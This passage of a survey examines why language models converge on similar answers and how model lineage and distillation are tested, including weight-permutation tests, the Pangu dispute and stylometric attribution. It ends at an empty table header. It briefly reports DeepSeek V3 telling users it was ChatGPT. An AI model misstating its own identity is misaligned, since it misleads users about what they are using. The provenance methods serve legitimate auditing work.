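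### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025) did include a matched human baseline in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, and used seven of the models, each from a different developer, for the main comparison. In one test, participants list creative uses for an object, such as a fork. In another, they start with a word and give a chain of up to 20 associations. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between two participants' answers, so higher numbers mean more variety.

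| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people. They scored slightly higher for originality on the uses test (0.711 against 0.696) and on the unrelated words (0.801 against 0.753), and lower on the chains (0.603 against 0.637). A model's answer could look original compared with one person's and still be nearly the same as another model's.

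The format of the answers explains part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Instructions to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" raised the models' distance on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Some of the human participants, who were recruited online, might have used chatbots, but their answers were about as varied as those in older in-person studies. The paper's very small *p*-values are less convincing than the size of the gaps, because they were calculated as if pairs of answers were independent, although the 21 pairs for each question come from only seven models.

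In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger says she first suspected that commercial models would be alike because they had all trained on "the entirety of the internet". The experiment can't test this because it didn't vary the training data. Variety was almost the same among five Llama models as among models from different developers (0.441 and 0.445), but the comparison was too small to detect a modest effect of model family.

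Models can agree with each other more often than people do without having learned from each other. Suppose 30% of people compare time to a river, 20% compare it to a thief, and the remaining 50% are spread evenly over 50 other ideas. Two randomly chosen people will have the same idea 13.5% of the time (0.3² + 0.2² + 50 × 0.01²). But if two models train on writing by separate groups of these people, and each learns to give the most common answer, they will agree every time. The human baseline shows that something concentrates the models' answers, and the next step is to find where in training this happens.

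### Comparing checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved at a particular point in training. Most developers keep theirs private, so outsiders can trace the stages of training in only a few open model families. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used two of these families from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. They gave the checkpoints the 100 requests from the hivemind study and measured the average similarity between each checkpoint's own answers.

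The first checkpoint comes after supervised fine-tuning, and the second comes after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a type of preference training. The third comes after reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
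| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that strong sameness is already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The requests that produced the most uniform answers at that stage also tended to do so later. Their conclusion fits OLMo well but Tulu less well, because Tulu's score of 0.706 is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, using the same embedding model and requests from the same set. For the smaller Tulu model, DPO may have produced much of the sameness.

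The table also lacks the base models, which can't reliably follow a request. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included the base model of OLMo 3 7B and measured how much of its variety each later stage removed, averaged over 15 tasks. In the "Think" version, which reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% and DPO another 4%. In the "Instruct" version, which answers directly, the same stages removed 38% and 23%. Both versions kept little more than a third of the original variety. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%, though they were much less accurate.

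The versions probably differ because their example answers came from different sources. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers for Think. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and regained some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the timing of the loss to the data. But the two datasets also differ in format, so the number of sources may not be the only cause.

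Differences in the breadth of fine-tuning examples could explain why studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. DPO would have plenty of variety left to remove after fine-tuning on a broad set of examples, but little after a narrow one.

Some of the lost variety is harmless because post-training also removes wrong answers. But on mathematics tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that 57–64% of the reduction remained when they compared only correct answers. In story writing, the effective number of different outputs per 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

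All these figures measure variety within a single model. Two models could each narrow to one answer and still differ from each other, so finding the training stage at which answers narrow doesn't by itself explain why different models narrow to the same one.

### The metaphor injection experiments

Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that supervised fine-tuning only reveals preferences the base model already has. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [vehicle]". None of the 30 metaphors used the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the vehicles they were watching for.

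The fine-tuned model still used some metaphors much more often than others. It usually compared time to a river and nostalgia to a photograph. On average, the most common comparison for a topic appeared in 39% of answers.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor used the vehicle that was already most common, that vehicle's share rose to an average of 69% (48–92% across topics). When it used the sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle appeared in only 1–12% of answers. Implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect at one copy each. The old favourites remained the most common, although their average share fell to 32%.

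The team also varied the number of copies for time, and the model began to call time a sandwich after five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning can amplify sameness but not introduce it, which is too strong given this result. Seven copies are only about 0.7% of this training set. Commercial sets can contain millions of examples, often written by a few teacher models, so a metaphor common in one teacher's output could easily appear many times. The experiment does show that a single example is unlikely to create a new habit.

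Claude wrote the 30 metaphors used to teach the model the format. None of them used the vehicles under study, but the model may still have learned a chatbot's general taste in metaphors from them. Repeating the experiment with metaphors by human poets would rule this out.

### Does the sameness come from pretraining?

More direct evidence comes from base models that have had no fine-tuning by the researchers. Fortier and colleagues prompted three of them to complete a metaphor. With a bare prompt, the answers were varied. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, each model developed favourites:

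| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that a model can give narrow answers before post-training. The evidence for agreement between models is more mixed. All three used the same vehicle for doubt and language, and related ones for hope, but they differed on nostalgia and even on time. For time, OLMo's base model most often used the thief, while the sample answers Fortier and colleagues print from every later OLMo checkpoint use the river. Either post-training or the different prompt changed the most common answer.

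Llama's most common metaphors changed too. After the light fine-tuning on format alone, language went from a bridge to a map, nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph, and hope from a light to a compass. A base model seems to have several candidates for its most common metaphor, and the prompt or the fine-tuning helps to select one. Fortier and colleagues suggest much the same. In one of their tests, a prompt with three familiar metaphors produced a river 82% of the time, while a prompt with three less conventional ones produced it 27% of the time.

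**Model-written web text** could explain some of the base models' preferences. All three models came out in 2024 or later, when the web already contained many ChatGPT answers. The words "Sure! Happy to help." might prompt a base model to imitate chatbot conversations it saw in pretraining. The sameness would then have entered during pretraining, as Fortier and colleagues say, but it would have originated in the post-training of earlier assistants. They raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others.

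An outsider could test this by giving the same prompts to a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT. EleutherAI's Pythia models would be suitable because they were trained on a collection published in 2020. If they also favour shadows for doubt and bridges for language, chatbot text isn't necessary for the effect. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because Pythia is also older and less capable.

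A preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues tested the obvious alternative explanation, the frequency of a phrase in the pretraining text, and found that frequency alone doesn't predict where answers converge. They didn't examine the pretraining collections in detail, so the mechanism remains unknown. A raw count may also be the wrong measure, since "river" might be rare near "time" in general but common where people explain what a metaphor is.

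The injection results come from one base model and five topics, and all the base models tested have 7 or 8 billion weights. Larger models might have different tendencies or be easier to train into new ones. Repeating the injections on OLMo and Qwen would show whether the river is easy to amplify in a model that produces the thief more often. Showing that pretraining text causes these tendencies would require changing that text and retraining.

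### Do raters prefer typical text?

A rival explanation is that preference training causes the sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters favour familiar text even when a less familiar answer is equally good. They call this typicality bias and cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to read.

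Their model of the bias begins with the reward *r* that a rater gives to answer *y*. Leaving out random noise, it is the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here π_base(*y*) is the base model's probability for the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training aims for a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best solution to that problem is proportional to π_base(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Substituting the reward gives

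$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises their base-model probabilities to a power greater than 1. Typicality bias would therefore be a reason for real training to sharpen a slight shared tendency, as with the atoms and scarecrow jokes earlier.

To estimate α, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The more probable answer tended to get a higher mark for helpfulness. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, both clearly above zero. These values can't go directly into the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness,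 so the raters' apparent preference for typical text may partly reflect a preference for good writing.

Typicality bias makes models agree only if their base models already lean the same way. Given the base models' time metaphors, it would push Llama further towards the river, and OLMo and Qwen further towards the thief. All three would end up at the river only if raters liked the river metaphor itself or something else in post-training favoured it.

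Human preferences could have contributed to the sameness in OLMo even though much of it appears before preference training. GPT-4, which had itself been trained on human preferences, wrote some of the example answers used in OLMo's supervised fine-tuning, and those answers could have passed on the taste of OpenAI's raters. Comparing checkpoints shows when a habit entered a particular model, but the habit may have started in a different model's preference training.

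*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with repetitive prose will reward it when judging.

Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the variety remains after post-training. Asking a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Rewording the request helped less in Schaeffer and colleagues' study. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the embeddings much more varied, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that wasn't statistically significant.

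Outsiders can examine a suspicious match between closed models by asking each for a longer list. If two assistants give the same first joke but different jokes after that, as in the forum post about the atoms joke, they may agree only on a popular joke. If their lists also share obscure jokes, especially ones that other assistants never tell, shared weights or copied outputs become more likely.

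## Testing whether two models share weights

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on almost every question they both missed, so they might be related. It makes sense to check whether one model was fine-tuned from the other, or both from the same base model, before looking for other causes, because fine-tuning leaves much of a model's behavior in place. The check is most reliable for open-weight models, since anyone can compare their weights directly.

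### Reordering the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models share weights. The null hypothesis is only that the models started training from separately drawn random weights, so they count as independent even if they trained on the same documents or one trained on the other's outputs.

The tests rely on a symmetry in the feed-forward layers of a transformer. Each of these layers contains thousands of *hidden units*, and their order doesn't affect what the network does as long as each unit keeps its weights. Each unit computes a number from the layer's input, and the layer multiplies that number by the unit's outgoing weights and adds up the results. If two units have the values 3 and 4 and the outgoing weights 2 and 5, the layer's output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. Swapping the units along with their weights gives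 4 × 5 + 3 × 2, which is still 26.

Order makes no difference to training either. Random initialisation doesn't favour any order, and the usual training methods treat a unit the same way wherever it sits. If *A* is the whole training process, θ₀ the starting weights and π a reordering, then

$$\pi(A(\theta_0)) = A(\pi(\theta_0))$$

Shuffling a trained model's units gives the model that training would have produced if the units had been shuffled the same way at the start. That shuffled start was just as likely as the real one, so an investigator can create many equally likely versions of the model in seconds, without retraining it.

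Now suppose the investigator wants to know whether model B is related to model A. If they started separately, B has no reason to resemble the real A more closely than it resembles the shuffled copies. The investigator compares B's weights, position by position, with those of the real A and of *T* shuffled copies. If *k* copies are at least as similar to B as the real A is, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+T}$$

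If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar to the other model as the original is, *p* is 1/100 = 0.01. If 24 of them are, *p* is 25/100 = 0.25. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit's weights but leaves the unit in its place, so a fine-tuned model is much closer to its parent than to any shuffled copy of that parent.

These p-values are exact regardless of the training data. Two models trained on the same documents might learn some of the same units, but in unrelated positions. The test can therefore distinguish shared lineage from shared training data, which comparing answers can't do.

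The lowest p-value that 99 copies can give is 0.01. To get lower values without much computation, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in A with a similar unit in B and calculate how well the pairs follow the original order. For a layer with four units, the pairs 1–1, 2–2, 3–4 and 4–3 have a rank correlation of 0.8. If the models started separately, every set of pairs is equally likely, so a standard formula turns the correlation into a p-value. Combining the p-values from all the layers makes the test very sensitive.

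Zhu and colleagues tried these methods on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related and 141 were not, and the tests identified all 69. Here are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | *p* from 99 copies | *p* from pairing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
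| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is a hard case because it was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The pairing method also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2 70B. Comparing outputs worked less well, since Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer to those of the unrelated Llama 1 and Amber than to those of its descendant CodeLlama.

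Anyone testing many pairs needs a stricter threshold than 0.01, which would produce one or two false alarms among 141 unrelated pairs. A much stricter threshold would miss few related pairs here because they score so low.

### Disguised weights and altered architectures

Someone who wanted to hide a copied model could shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The outputs would stay the same, but the tests above would miss the relationship. Those tests also require both models to have the same architecture.

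Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection, and multiplies their results together:

$$f(x) = D\,\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux\big)$$

Here *G* holds the gate weights, *U* the up-projection weights and *D* the outgoing weights, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. Moving a unit requires moving its rows in *G* and *U* together. The robust test runs the same text through both models, pairs their units by gate values, pairs them again by up-projection values, and checks whether the two sets of pairs agree. If unit 5 in the original has become unit 812 in the copy, both pairings should match those two units.

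For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was again too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for unrelated models. The test still worked after the researchers replaced any one of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward layers with one twice as wide, trained from scratch. The test can also compare individual layers. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test showed which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept.

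Unlike the reordering test, the robust test has no proof behind it. If two separately started models learned very similar units from the same text, both pairings might find the same matches, and the models would look related. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different document order. They applied the robust test and three reordering-based tests at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. But that value, 0.027, came from the robust test at the last checkpoint, after its p-values had fallen steadily from 0.809 to 0.343. Four values are too few to show a trend, and the results for the 141 unrelated pairs are reassuring, but it would be worth repeating the experiment with a longer training run.

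None of these tests can show whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. A tiny p-value indicates that the two models share weights somewhere in their history, but not which model came first.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper that used a cruder weight fingerprint to accuse Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, released four days earlier, from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel subnetworks. The paper claimed that Huawei had made it by *upcycling*, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continuing to train it.

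Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compared 12 models using their attention matrices, the weights that let a model draw on earlier words. For each type of matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves and correlated them between models. Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four types of attention matrix, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

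The paper has some useful controls, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba is known to have upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. Its curve remained much like its parent's. Pangu's feed-forward layers also resembled those of Qwen-2.5 14B. The match was unusual enough to investigate.

A high correlation between two models' curves doesn't prove descent. Unrelated models correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, so something other than lineage must make their curves similar. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, which makes high correlations more likely. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values, but an ordinary p-value tests whether the correlation is zero, which is the wrong baseline when unrelated models already correlate. Some Qwen models also correlate with each other at up to 0.9, and the paper describes the family as sharing training infrastructure and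 methods. If those models started from separate weights, a similar training recipe can produce a score close to Pangu's. Comparing against shuffled copies of a model wouldn't give a better baseline, because shuffling a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation, so every copy would score the same as the original.

Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost. Huawei replied that the code for some basic components drew on open-source projects, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the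 notice. But the code that runs a network is separate from its trained weights, so reusing code wouldn't explain matching weights, except perhaps by giving the two models a similar design.

ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions a former employee who claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

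Both models' weights are public, so outsiders could apply the robust test layer by layer, comparing Qwen's feed-forward layers with each of Pangu's subnetworks. A positive result would be much stronger evidence than the correlation, but a negative one would be harder to interpret. Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as Llemma's extra training used, and nobody knows whether traces of an earlier model would survive that much training.

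### Testing a closed model through its answers

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, so they have to look in its answers for signs that it was derived from another model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random short prompts with no obvious continuation to the suspect model and a possible parent. They record only the first token of each answer and count how often the two models' tokens match.

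Unrelated models also match sometimes, so the researchers measure how often the suspect matches several control models. The controls should be similar to the possible parent in purpose and ability but not ancestors of the suspect. The researchers report a relationship only if the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches any control. The procedure limits the overall risk of a false positive from random variation to 5%.

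That 5% accounts only for chance in which prompts the tester draws. If the suspect is more similar to the possible parent than to the controls for a reason other than shared weights, such as similar training data, using more prompts makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 33% of prompts and the closest control on 30%. The difference isn't significant with 1,000 prompts (*p* ≈ 0.07), but it is with 3,000 (*p* ≈ 0.006), even if the extra matches come entirely from shared documents.

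On a benchmark of 531 small models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 let the test find 77% of the real relationships instead of 56%, but the share of reported relationships that were real fell from 95% to 92%. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from this varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real.

**Stemma** (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses shared mistakes instead, as the manuscript scholars do, and takes its name from their field. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the source model gets wrong. The source must give the same wrong answer when the options are rotated and strongly prefer it to the alternatives, and an unrelated model should rarely choose it. The suspect model then answers each question with the options in four different orders, and its score is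 the share of the 160 answers that match the source's.

With Qwen-2.5 7B as the source, the version trained to follow instructions chose the same option as the source on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers treat as unrelated, matched the source on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the instruction-trained version and 21 for Qwen3-1.7B.

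Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 88, which would turn 1-to-20 odds that two models are related into roughly 4-to-1 odds. But the 1% is based on only about seven false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs, and the rate could be higher for a suspect model that had learned the same mistakes from the same documents. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

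In the same benchmark, the first-token test of Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19.4% of related pairs at that false-positive rate. Much of its shortfall against Stemma came from the chat format that assistants put around a prompt, which changes how an answer begins. When every model received plain text, the first-token test ranked pairs slightly better overall than Stemma, although Stemma was better at the 1% threshold. Stemma needs the source's scores for each answer option, so an outsider can use it to compare a closed suspect with an open-weight source, but not two closed models. The first-token test needs only outputs from both models, so it can compare two closed models if the companies' interfaces allow suitable prompts.

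A model can have several ancestors if it is a fine-tune of a fine-tune, or a merge of two models. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a set of ancestors instead of one. They send incomplete sentences to the target model and a group of candidates, and measure how different each candidate's answers are from the target's. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than expected by chance, they add it to the set and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when the remaining candidates are about equally close.

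This method's 5% error rate is the chance of missing a true ancestor, given enough prompts, and doesn't limit the chance of naming a false one. The test at each step assumes that unrelated candidates are all equally far from the target, but one with similar training data may well be closer than the others and end up in the set. In a trial with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both 96% of the time, and the average set contained 2.1 models. This makes it good for narrowing a long list before a more detailed investigation.

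### When common data looks like common weights

*TokenPrint*, another behavioural fingerprint, shows how easily data and lineage can be confused. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each sentence, they listed the 20 tokens that each model's late internal state favoured most. They then scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens the two lists shared by the number of different tokens across both lists. Two lists with 13 tokens in common would score 13/27 = 0.48.

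When two models have similar vocabularies, their answers share some tokens whatever sentence they are given. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues subtracted the overlap between the models' answers to different sentences.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
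| Same model family, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top row shows three sizes of Pythia, which were trained on the same text but don't share weights. They scored higher than models that had inherited weights, so an investigator who treated a high score as proof of lineage would have picked the wrong pairs.

The test fails in fewer cases than the averages suggest. DeepSeek made all three fine-tuned models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. Their overlaps with their bases ranged from 0.29 to 0.57. More ordinary fine-tuning changes a model much less. Two Qwen models trained to follow instructions scored 0.76 and 0.81 with their bases, well above the Pythia pairs. The vocabulary correction also nearly eliminates the gap between shared data and shared weights. A score near 0.8 is therefore good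 evidence of shared weights, while a score between 0.3 and 0.6 could come from either shared weights or shared data.

The Pythia models also share a developer and a training recipe, but these don't seem to be the main reason for their similarity. Wu and colleagues compared them with other models trained on the same dataset, the Pile. RWKV-4, which isn't a transformer, overlapped with the Pythia models as much as they did with each other. Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another company and divides text into tokens differently, had a corrected overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for models without a documented relationship. Both figures come from the models' final outputs.

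TokenPrint is better at finding a model's close relatives than at identifying its base. For each of five DeepSeek models, the true base was among the two closest of 33 candidates, but it ranked first for only one. For another, the closest match was a newer Qwen model that can't have been the base.

Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can cause false matches in their test too. The best protection is a control model that trained on the same text as the possible parent but started from different weights. If the suspect model matches the parent no better than it matches this control, shared training data is enough to explain the similarity. Suitable controls exist for Pythia and a few other open models. Outsiders can't choose one for a closed assistant, because they don't know exactly what it trained on.

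Developers could establish whether two models share weights without publishing those weights. Google and Writer, for example, could give an auditor access to the weights of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, and the auditor could run the weight tests and release only the p-values. If the models turned out to have started from separate weights, their nearly identical errors would need another explanation. One model might have trained on the other's outputs, which the weight tests can't detect.

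## Testing whether one model was trained on another's outputs

Weight tests can't detect distillation, so evidence of it has to come from the suspected model's outputs and behavior, the probabilities it assigns to the teacher model's text, or the records of the company that developed the teacher. The evidence that is easiest to collect is the weakest of these.

### Asking the model who made it

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. This could happen even if DeepSeek did not deliberately train V3 on ChatGPT's outputs, because a base model trained on ChatGPT conversations posted on the web may predict that an assistant asked for its name will say "ChatGPT".

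A model calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Suppose 40% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so do 20% of models that were only trained on web text about it. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the odds of distillation from 1:20 to 1:10. A model giving its correct name is no stronger as evidence against distillation, because a developer can replace "ChatGPT" throughout the training data in seconds or put the right name in the model's system prompt.

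When a model claims to be another assistant, the claim is stronger evidence of training on that assistant's outputs if few people write about the assistant, because the model is less likely to have picked up the claim from the web. A sudden change in the claim between two versions of a model is also stronger evidence than a single claim, especially if the versions came out only months apart and had much the same web to learn from.

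### Family trees of favourite words

Writing style is harder to edit than a name. In 2025 the developer Sam Paech reported that an update to DeepSeek's R1 favoured words and expressions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also favoured. His method lists the words each model uses much more often than people do, measures how much the lists overlap, and groups similar models in a tree like those biologists draw for species. Paech suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's.

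A tree-building program gives every model a nearest neighbour, whether or not anyone copied anything. It also assumes that branches never rejoin, so it can't correctly place a model trained on the outputs of two others. The informative part of Paech's result is the change from one version of R1 to the next. DeepSeek's older data would presumably have affected both versions, so something new probably caused the difference. It could have been Gemini's outputs, or data from a vendor whose writers or models had a similar style.

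### Which company's model wrote this?

Language models have become good at recognising style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models, the *detectors*, some of which may have been among the 34, to name each text's author without web access or a list of candidates.

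Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Fable 5.2 was right on all but two. For the other eight companies, Fable managed 35%, Opus 20% and Argon 12%. These averages hide a sharp change between versions:

| Model that wrote the texts | Released | Fable 5.2 right | Opus 5.5 right | Argon right |
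|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | September 2025 | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 89% | 68% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1% | 3% | 1% |

All three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. They attributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7 and two MiniMax models to OpenAI's GPT. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that the companies distilled Claude and GPT.

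An alternative explanation is that a detector gives a famous name when it can't identify the author, and this certainly happens. When Fable answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, misattributing roughly 285 texts by other companies' models to Claude. When it answered "OpenAI", it was right 39% of the time. Detectors are also poor at identifying recent models. Fable named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

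Answers of "Claude" from Opus and Argon were nearly worthless as evidence about Kimi, because the two models had already attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude. Fable's answers are more useful because it used to recognise Moonshot's style. A new version usually keeps enough of its company's style to be recognisable, and Opus attributed two OpenAI and Google models to the right companies even though they were released after Opus. If K3 still wrote like K2.6, Fable should have answered "Moonshot" at least sometimes.

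The detectors also had to list the features behind each answer, which helps separate resemblance from guessing. For most open-weight models that they mistook for Claude, they cited few of the features that distinguish Claude's writing. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. For these two, all three detectors noted the dry wit they also found in Claude's texts, Opus noted endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted dashes with spaces around them. They found these features much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM texts. Opus and Argon also answered "Claude" for K2 but cited far fewer Claude-like features there, which suggests that they weren't just inventing reasons to fit their answers.

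Desai and colleagues also ran a stylometric analysis, which compares measured features of the texts instead of relying on a detector's judgement. They found the same shifts, even after removing the dense style that recent models from many companies share. So K3 probably writes more like Claude than its predecessors did. Training on Claude's outputs would explain that well, but we can't tell from the texts whether Moonshot collected those outputs itself, bought them from a vendor or found them on the web.

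### Choices the task leaves open

A model working as an agent chooses which tools to call, such as a function that looks up a customer's booking, as well as how to word its answers. Many of these calls are unavoidable. An agent cannot cancel a flight without calling the cancellation tool, so two models both calling it shows only that both can do the task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore discard the unavoidable calls and compare the rest in *When Agents Look the Same*.

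For a task *t*, let 𝓜ₜ be the models that completed it successfully. A tool is mandatory if all of them used it, and optional if some did and others didn't:

$$\text{Mandatory}_t = \bigcap_{M \in \mathcal{M}_t} \text{Tools}(M,t) \qquad \text{Optional}_t = \bigcup_{M \in \mathcal{M}_t} \text{Tools}(M,t) \setminus \text{Mandatory}_t$$

Two models agree on an optional tool if both use it or both skip it. If a task has four optional tools and the models make the same choice on three, they score 75% on that task. The average over all tasks is their optional-tool agreement.

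Yang and colleagues tested 18 models on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and compared each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode. Besides optional tools, they scored habits in the order of calls, such as checking a record after changing it, and habits in passing one tool's result to another. Here are some of the results, in per cent:

| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Optional tools | Order of calls | Reuse of results | Average |
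|---|---|---|---|---|
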